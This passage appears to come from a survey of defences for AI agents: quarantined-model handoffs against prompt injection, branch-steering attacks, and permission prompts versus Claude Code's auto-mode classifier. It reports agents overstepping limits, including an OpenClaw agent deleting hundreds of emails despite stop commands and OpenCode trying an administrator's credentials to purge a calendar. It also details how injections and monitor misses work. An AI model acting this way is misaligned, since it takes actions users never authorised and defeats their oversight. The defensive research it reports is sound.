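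*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, splits the model's input into separate channels for the developer's instructions and outside data, and trains the model to follow instructions only in the instruction channel. One model can then read the full text and act on it. But the protection depends on what the model has learned, and Jacob and colleagues cite attacks that get past this kind of training. A typed handoff keeps instructions out even if the quarantined model obeys the attacker completely.

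The table applies each design to the request about Bob's document.

| Design | What the model choosing the action sees | If someone has put a false address in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | The name of a variable | The document goes to the false address |
| CaMeL | The name of a variable | A policy can block the email or ask the user |
| FIDES | The name of a variable, or a short typed answer | A policy can block the email |
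| Typed handoff | A choice from a list, such as the user's contacts | The false address is not on the list, but a wrong contact may be |
| StruQ | The notes, in a separate channel | The model may use it, because a false address is not an instruction |

### Results with and without the handoff

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with an unprotected and a protected version. They measured how often the agents completed their tasks when not under attack, and how often attacks succeeded.

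| Agent | Model | Task success, unprotected → protected | Attack success, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the privileged model never reads the text that contains the attack. The tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The researchers used only one attack text for each agent, so a persistent attacker could probably do better against the unprotected versions.

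### Shopping: two scores for each review

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. It gets a request for a product with certain features and a maximum price, searches the store, opens product pages and buys something. WebShop has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated some with GPT-4o. For the attack, they picked one review of the product the agent should buy and added a false warning with an instruction to leave the page.

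In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers:

- `review_support`: how strongly the review supports the product, from 0 to 10
- `review_relevance`: how relevant and coherent the review is, from 0 to 10

The agent calculates the median of each score and counts the reviews. The privileged model uses these numbers along with the rest of the product page.

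Task success rose from 109 to 112 of 500 requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are low because WebShop is hard. Even a system that other researchers trained specifically for it succeeded on 28.7%.

The result is little help in judging how much useful information is lost when two numbers replace the reviews. WebShop scores a purchase on whether the product fits the request, and the researchers added the reviews afterwards, so the agent can often choose correctly without them. A real customer might want to know that a shoe runs small, but neither score can show that.

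The privileged model still reads the seller's product description. That is reasonable if only reviewers are untrusted, as the researchers assume. On a marketplace where anyone can open a shop, an attacker could put instructions in the description, so a developer would have to quarantine the description too.

### Scheduling: times from a fixed list

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email and can read the user's calendar, so the recipient might try to make it reveal private appointments. Jacob and colleagues invented week-long calendars for 200 people and ran 100 email exchanges between pairs of them. In the attack, the recipient asks for the calendar's contents before agreeing to meet. The unprotected agent sent private details in 63 of the 100 exchanges.

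The quarantined model in the protected version reads the emails and fills in two fields:

- `suggested_time_list`: the recipient's suggested times, each chosen from fixed one-hour slots
- `meeting_description`: free text about the meeting, in a variable that the privileged model can't read

The privileged model compares the suggested times with the calendar and either books a meeting or proposes other times. A separate model writes the reply without access to the recipient's emails. The handoff loses almost no useful information here because scheduling requires little from the emails except a time, but it would lose a condition such as "Tuesday, if my train is on time".

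A recipient can still learn when the user is busy by suggesting one meeting time after another. People also reveal this when they arrange meetings themselves. The test wouldn't count it as a leak because it checks only for the planted phrase.

The meeting description could cause a more serious problem. When the agent books the meeting, it copies this text into the calendar, which the privileged model can read. If the model reads event descriptions when it next schedules something, the recipient's text will reach it after all. The experiment scored each exchange separately, so it didn't test this. A developer could hide the descriptions of events that came from other people, or keep the text labeled as untrusted, as CaMeL and FIDES do for values within a task.

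### Bug fixing: locations instead of an explanation

For the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns:

- `bug_category`: one of 52 types, such as a race condition or an incorrect return value
- `fix_scope`: a small local fix, a fix in several places or a complex fix
- `code_regions`: a list of places in the code, each with a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug"

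Software numbers the files in advance. The quarantined model returns a file's number, because a file name would be free text, and the software converts the number back into a name.

A planner model then reads the handoff and a clean copy of the code, and writes three plans for fixing the bug. It can write them in ordinary prose because it has never seen the report. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. Finally, the privileged model uses the handoff and that plan to change the code.

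Of 180 real bugs in public software, the unprotected agent fixed 123 and the protected one fixed 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to losing the bug reports' explanations, which are often important for finding the right repair. Suppose someone reports that a billing function should charge for the month's last day but doesn't. The handoff can describe this as a boundary problem in lines 40 to 52. The planner may find those lines and still be unable to tell whether the customer should pay for that day. The judge has this information but can only choose from the three existing plans, so it can't flag the error if all three leave the day out.

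A larger schema could include more details, but no fixed list covers everything that software might be supposed to do. The quarantined model also has to decide what to pass on. *Twin Agent* (2026) criticises such designs because the quarantined model must condense everything it has read, even though the privileged model may need only a small part for its next decision.

Jacob and colleagues argue that 45.0% is still useful because an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, fixed 48.0% of the bugs without protection in SWE-bench Lite, the benchmark they drew on. That comparison is generous, since the older model's score covers the full benchmark, while theirs covers only some of the tasks left after they removed feature requests. A developer choosing between the protected and unprotected versions would compare 45.0% with 68.3% for the same model. Giving up a third of the fixes may be sensible for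 a public project where anyone can file a report, but less so for a company whose own staff write all the reports.

The researchers also needed considerable testing to arrive at this handoff, using 52 other tasks. Each new kind of agent would need similar work.

### What a hostile review can still change

A typed handoff keeps out instructions but can still carry false information. Two scores from 0 to 10 allow 11 × 11 = 121 messages per review, or about 6.9 bits (log₂ 121), while a text of 100 lower-case letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits. *L3M* (2026) describes a stricter reader for bug reports, which answers a question with one of three fixed words. Each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence from the page, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more.

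These limits depend on the range of values. An integer with no maximum could encode a sentence, using two digits for each letter, and a capable model might decode it. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short to prevent attacks of this kind, and the range of each number needs to be limited for the same reason. If the provider doesn't enforce a minimum and maximum, a developer can check the scores in software or offer a list of the 11 permitted values.

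The number of bits in a message doesn't show how much harm it can do. If a true/false field decides whether to issue a refund, an attacker may need to control only that one bit. In a pattern that Willison describes, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is one of this month's invoices, and the agent sends the files marked as invoices to the accounting department. A hostile file can't change the answers about other files, but it can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, and the agent will then send it to accounting.

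In the shopping agent, the median limits one reviewer's influence. For example, five reviews might have support scores of 3, 7, 8, 8 and 9 before hostile reviews replace some of the favourable ones.

| Hostile reviews | Scores, in order | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 7.0 |
| One, which turns the 9 into a 0 | 0, 3, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Two, which also turn an 8 into a 0 | 0, 0, 3, 7, 8 | 3 | 3.6 |
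| Three, which turn both 8s and the 9 into 0s | 0, 0, 0, 3, 7 | 0 | 2.0 |

One hostile review lowers the median by one point. Two lower it to 3, but only because an honest reviewer gave that score. If the three honest scores had been 7, 8 and 8, the median would have been 7. Three hostile reviews out of five can set the median to any score.

This protection works only if the quarantined model reads each review separately. If it read all five in one request, a single hostile review could change every score. The relevance score adds little protection. The agent calculates the two medians independently, so an irrelevant review still counts towards the support score. Even if the agent dropped irrelevant reviews, a review that controlled the quarantined model could make it return a 10 for relevance.

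A reviewer can also lie about the product, and the quarantined model will correctly output a support score of 0. The guarantee that Jacob and colleagues give doesn't cover such lies, just as it doesn't cover the email with the false departure day. The shop has to handle them the way it handles fake reviews that mislead human customers, for example by counting only verified purchases.

False information can also make an agent choose the wrong action from those its plan permits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper studies agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its plan has to include instructions for different situations, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can then get the agent to click on an advertisement by making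 it look like a cookie notice, without adding anything to the plan.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. Their attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that separated planning from reading the screen. They then built COBRA. Before reading any untrusted content, it decides which websites, operations and values each branch of the plan may use. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, and without an attack it kept 97% of the separated agent's task success.

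COBRA's limits would stop an agent from following a false notice to an unapproved website. But they wouldn't correct a false review score, because 0 and 8 are both permitted values and the user has authorised the agent both to buy the product and to keep looking.

### Free text inside a schema

The privileged model in these three agents never reads free text from the quarantined one. Many other systems pass on JSON with text fields such as `summary` or `notes`, which can fit the schema and still contain an instruction, just as the original email could. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that attacks succeed much less often when tools return structured data (JSON or YAML) than when they return free-form text, but describes the resulting separation as only partial.

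Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested how much of the protection comes from the format and how much from splitting the agent. They used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that can call many tools, to run an email assistant that can read and send messages. Attacks hidden in incoming emails try to make the assistant send a message that the user never requested.

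The attacks came from a public Microsoft challenge with 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao took the 22,899 different texts that had succeeded in the challenge's first phase and tried them on a single agent running gpt-5-mini. Only 649 (2.83%) worked, and the researchers used these to compare four versions of the assistant.

| Version | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
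| One agent, with JSON formatting | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, without JSON formatting | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, with JSON formatting | 0 | 0% |

With JSON formatting alone, the model that reads the hostile email can still send messages, so it may fill in the fields and also follow the attacker's instructions. This version did worst when the attacker also wanted budget figures from the user's email, with 49 of 173 attacks succeeding. In the two-agent versions, the model that reads the email can't send one, and the model that can send email receives only a summary.

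The schema contained the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. In the version with both protections, 63.7% of the injections left traces in the summaries. Software checked the summaries for email addresses, fragments of commands and familiar attack phrases, but it only recorded what it found, so every summary reached the second agent. That agent didn't act on any of the injections. Its success therefore depended partly on how the model responded to suspicious text, whereas the privileged model in the design by Jacob and colleagues would never have received that text.

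Cheng and Tsao tested this two-agent version on 649 texts that people had written before it existed, to defeat other systems. An attacker who knew about the summary could write an email whose malicious request looks like a normal action item, and the first agent might copy it into the list. The zero result does not measure how often that would work.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that JSON improves on isolation. The single agent's 100% results from how the researchers chose the attacks. Models can respond differently to the same text, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second try even without a defence. That would exaggerate the benefit of all three protected versions. The researchers also don't report how often the assistant still completed its ordinary work.

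Some agents have to write free text, such as an assistant that answers email. *CapLite* (2026) therefore sets different rules for different fields of an action. A recipient, account or amount must come from the user's own request, while a model may write the message body using untrusted material. A hostile email can then influence what the assistant writes but can't redirect the message to a new address. An audit of 25,452 test runs found no action that broke these rules.

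However, the rules don't cover what the message says. If a hostile email makes the assistant tell the right supplier to use the wrong bank account, the recipient field will still be correct. To catch this, someone would have to read the message before it goes out.

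## Coding assistants: permission prompts and who catches dangerous commands

A coding assistant may ask its user to read and approve actions dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. It has the user's own access, so one bad command can delete months of work, publish a password or damage a live database. Until August 2026, it asked the user before most such actions by default. Anthropic then made a second AI model the usual reviewer, arguing that it catches far more dangerous commands than people do.

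### How the prompts work

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic shows an example in its documentation, for a command that runs a project's tests. The prompt contains a short description, the exact command (`npm test`) and four possible answers:

- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a model reviews later actions
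- no.

The second answer saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same project. A user who answers "no" can type a reason, which Claude takes into account as it continues. Without a reason, Claude normally stops until the user writes again.

Claude Code runs some read-only commands, such as those that list files, without a prompt. Users and administrators can add rules that allow an action, require a prompt for it or deny it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, so a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks the harmless one that lists stored files, even if another rule allows it.

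The software around the model enforces these rules. When the model proposes a command, the software holds it until a rule or the user allows or blocks it. An instruction typed to the model can change which commands it proposes but not which ones the software permits. The rules match a command's text, not its effect, so Anthropic recommends adding a sandbox when a restriction has to hold. A sandbox limits the files and websites a command can reach.

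### An instruction to "confirm before acting"

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent running on OpenClaw, the open-source platform in Cheng and Tsao's email tests, to go through her inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) identifies her as director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. In her account, which Willison reproduces, she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can read. The agent lost her instruction and started deleting emails.

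Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that and twice told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and killed its processes. The agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and Yue called it a "rookie mistake". In a later exchange quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent wrote that it had violated her instruction and promised not to do it again. That promise was only text in the conversation, so another compaction could remove it too.

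*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. If the email software had required approval for each deletion, nothing would have been deleted until Yue approved it, whether or not the model still had her message.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found similar failures among 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56 reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of these and lost it through compaction in 28; some involved both. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that compaction has removed from its input.

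Instructions still affect how often agents overreach, or act beyond what the user asked for. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes "Overeager Coding Agents", a study of about 7,500 runs. In the study, removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0% to 17.1%.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a small test of coding agents with a written rules file and with a gate, which is software that blocks forbidden requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, all from the assistant OpenCode. In one of those steps, OpenCode kept trying to call a function that purges a calendar, using every credential it had, including an administrator's from a backup file. The gate refused seven times and stopped it. With a neutral rules file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These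 numbers are too small to rank the two controls, and the test was inconclusive by its own preset criteria.

Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works in a user's accounts while the user is away, also relies on an enforced pause. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) explains that the agent asks for approval on a card outside the model, so nothing in an email or web page it reads can give that approval for the user.

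### When users stop reading

An enforced pause does little good if the user approves everything. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, which it attributed to approval fatigue. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. If five commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with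 permission prompts turned off.

The 290 reports collected by Zhong and colleagues date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 assistants, with 97 reports about Claude Code. Problems with user review contributed in 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions ran under automatic approval, often because the user had turned on "YOLO mode" to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision. Six reports involved both problems.

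A permission prompt can be too long or too short to be informative. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, changed it and searched the result. The user chose the option not to be asked again about `sed -i`, which can also edit other files. The much shorter `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. Clearer screens could help with prompts like these, unless the user has already turned the prompts off.

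The researchers also found that the model contributed to 168 cases and the software around it to 218. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved harm that could not be undone. The reports don't show how common any of these failures are, because people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong.

### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. It handles each action in these steps:

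1. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead, as do actions that match a narrow allow rule. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
2. Most other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
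4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. Jacob and colleagues kept untrusted text away from their privileged model for the same reason. A separate check scans what Claude reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

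The classifier also has to judge what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name. The command was well-formed, but the job might have been the wrong one or belonged to someone else. The customer who wants to cancel "my Tuesday booking" could have the same problem. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

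Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March. A false block stops a harmless action, and a miss lets a dangerous one through.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff's assistants | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

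The second check reduces false blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real cases of overreach. That is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, one user's request that Claude "clean up" a proposed code change did not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A person reviewing the command could have refused it, but the classifier had to infer from earlier messages whether the user had agreed.

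According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the classifier blocks an action if the user has said something like "don't push", but compaction can remove that message. This happened to Yue's instruction. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which compaction doesn't affect.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

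The testers rejected 143 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
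| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some of the 110 commands that got past both may have looked harmless to any reviewer who saw only the command.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the result, because most testers were already approving dangerous commands near the start. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have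 rejected about 179 commands instead of 143, still far fewer than the classifier did.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer who knows which database is live might notice a command that threatens it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people improve after a mistake or a warning.

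Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in an article explaining why it was changing the default. The article doesn't list the planted commands or explain how they were chosen. If they came from the categories the classifier is instructed to block, the test favoured the classifier. The study doesn't report false blocks either. The 0.4% figure from March suggests they are rare, but it comes from Anthropic's own staff and an earlier version.

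Even with these weaknesses, the difference is too large to dismiss. To match the classifier, developers would have to do more than six times as well on their own projects as the testers did in the study. But the result applies to people answering a stream of prompts, not to a specialist carefully checking one important change. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

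Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The data also came only from accounts that agreed to share it, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

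### Why people reject plans more often

Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic cites the difference as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but the difference could have other causes.

Most individual commands are harmless, so there may be less to reject. That can't be the whole explanation, because testers in the tester study also approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Fatigue probably contributes too, since users see far more permission prompts than plans. But even early in a session, testers rejected only 17% of dangerous commands.

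Plans are easier to understand than commands because a plan describes in ordinary language what Claude intends to do, while a command may be a line of code whose effect depends on files the user can't see. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts fit this explanation.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. The rejection option for a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell Claude what to change, so someone who dislikes only one part of a plan will choose it. Rejecting a command interrupts work already under way, and without a comment it usually stops Claude. Many of the 39% may therefore be requests for improvements unrelated to safety. People who use plan mode may also be more interested in reviewing the work than those who don't.

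To find out whether people catch more danger in plans, researchers would have to put a dangerous step in one and count how many users reject it, as Anthropic did with commands. The difference between 3% and 39% does show that users are willing to reject a proposal when they can understand it and easily ask for a change.

### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic also paid two outside companies to attack auto mode and published a summary of their results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on both those attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of how often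 the classifier misses danger in ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Assistant and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
| Claude Code, no prompts or classifier (average) | 0.09% |
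| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks developed against the newer ones might have worked more often. The comparison with Codex also leaves out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

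Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results and gave an example of an attack he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Yan cites an outside study, AmPermBench, in which automated reviewers missed some overreach after deliberately ambiguous requests.

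### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users who had already chosen another mode could keep it. Vonk (2026) had switched to auto mode voluntarily in June, but writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that making it the default is different because it also affects people who have never thought about the choice.

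Besides safety, Anthropic wanted Claude to work for longer without interruption, which auto mode allows. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, since the most active developers may also have been the first to adopt it.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The 1,053-tester study and the two outside tests covered only Claude Code. Spotting a dangerous shell command is different from spotting a badly worded email, so the 89% figure may not apply to those apps.

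According to Anthropic, by late November auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with settings for US health-privacy law. Automated runs with no user present also start in Manual mode, and they block any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

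Users can approve an action that the classifier has blocked, but since 30 October they can do so only if they can read the whole action on the approval screen. They can't approve it if, for example, the terminal window is too small to show all of it, according to Anthropic's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Automated approval has since spread to finished code. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes Claude Ship, Anthropic's beta service, which can approve routine changes under a policy the team writes and send riskier ones to a person. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security problems, and recommends that most customers watch its decisions before relying on them.

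Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. To do this, developers now have to switch to Manual mode or write a rule that requires a prompt for those actions. Auto mode applies such rules, but developers have to write them before a dangerous command comes up.

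## What an approval screen has to show

A developer who reviews high-stakes actions can judge them only from what the approval screen shows, and most screens show just the next action. Seeing the next action can be enough to catch a command that deletes a live database. But an agent can also break a user's rule through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

### A permitted action that breaks the rule

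Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks the user for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

Every part of this request looks fine. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's rule because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the action to earlier events. Sending the file to a stranger would be a local violation, which the recipient's address would reveal.

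A prompt that shows only one action can't reveal a violation that arises from several actions together, however precisely it describes that one. In this example, the reviewer could open the attachment and see the rows, but content doesn't always reveal its source. If the agent had paraphrased a confidential contract in an email, the reviewer might mistake the paraphrase for ordinary business correspondence.

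### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which connects the pending action to the events behind it. They compared it with three other screens. For the invoice request, the four would show roughly the following:

| Screen | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Short description | The agent wants to send a report to the auditor |
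| Exact arguments | The same, plus the tool, the file `report.csv` and the recipient |
| Full log | The same, plus the user's rule and every recorded event in order of time |
| Ledger | The facts in the full log, rearranged around what the action would do |

The ledger shows the user's rule word for word at the top. Below the rule, it shows the file's history beside a card that lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the approve and deny buttons, a statement connects the file's history to the proposed action: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and sending it would pass it to the auditor. The screen highlights the events that support this statement, and the reviewer can open them.

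Neither the ledger nor the full log labels the action a violation, so the two screens contain the same facts and comparing them tests only how those facts are arranged. The reviewer still has to apply the rule. The statement that a file was built from raw invoice rows may not be enough for that, because a file of totals would be built from them too. To tell a file of rows from a file of totals, the reviewer needs the event showing that the agent selected the rows themselves.

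The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 proposed actions, six legitimate and six malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps before the decision.

### More facts, or the same facts in a better order

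| Result | Short description | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

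Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when they saw the ledger instead of the full log.

The last step is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore have made no difference, or even slightly increased unsafe approvals. The researchers don't report an interval for the 22.5-point drop, but one of the same width would run from about 11 to 34 points, excluding zero.

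The study can't show which information helped most, because the full log added the user's rule and the history together. Repeating the rule may have accounted for much of the benefit. The study also doesn't report whether people who saw the first two screens learned the rule in some other way. A real user would at least remember roughly what they had asked for.

The clearest benefit of rearranging the facts was speed. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, although the interval barely excludes zero. Decisions with either screen took about twice as long as with the short description and were much more demanding. At the median time, 100 ledger decisions would take 55 minutes, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the end.

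The ledger may not help with the most complicated violations. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen, though 30 decisions per screen are too few to rule out a benefit. For example, an agent might copy the invoice rows into a spreadsheet, use it to write a report and attach the report to an email. One sentence about the attachment may be too short to explain that chain, so Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

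Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. Their volunteers also judged invented requests, half of them malicious, whereas attacks are much rarer in ordinary work. The ledger had the highest overall accuracy in the study, 80.8%. But if only one request in 100 were malicious and people approved malicious and legitimate requests at the same rates as in the study, the ledger would have the lowest accuracy, about 86%, and the short description the highest, about 91%. The ledger would still stop more attacks, but its users would refuse more legitimate requests. The approval rates might also change, because people who rarely see an attack may become less careful.

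### When the screen itself is wrong

Every statement the volunteers saw on the ledger was correct. In a real system, software has to work out those statements, and Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately.

The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and effects and ignores the agent's own description of its work. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file after reading three others, the new file inherits the history of all three, even if the agent didn't use all of them. This avoids losing track of a sensitive source, but it can also link a file to material it doesn't contain. CaMeL and FIDES track sources in a similar way so that software can block an action, while the ledger also uses the result to inform a person.

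Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's rule and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is too incomplete to decide, "unknown". In a test of 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. Among 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

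A missed violation is especially dangerous when the reviewer trusts the screen. If the monitor lost the connection between the invoice rows and `report.csv`, the ledger would show the user's rule and an ordinary transfer to an approved auditor, with no sign of a conflict. The reviewer could still find the problem in the event history, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to look there.

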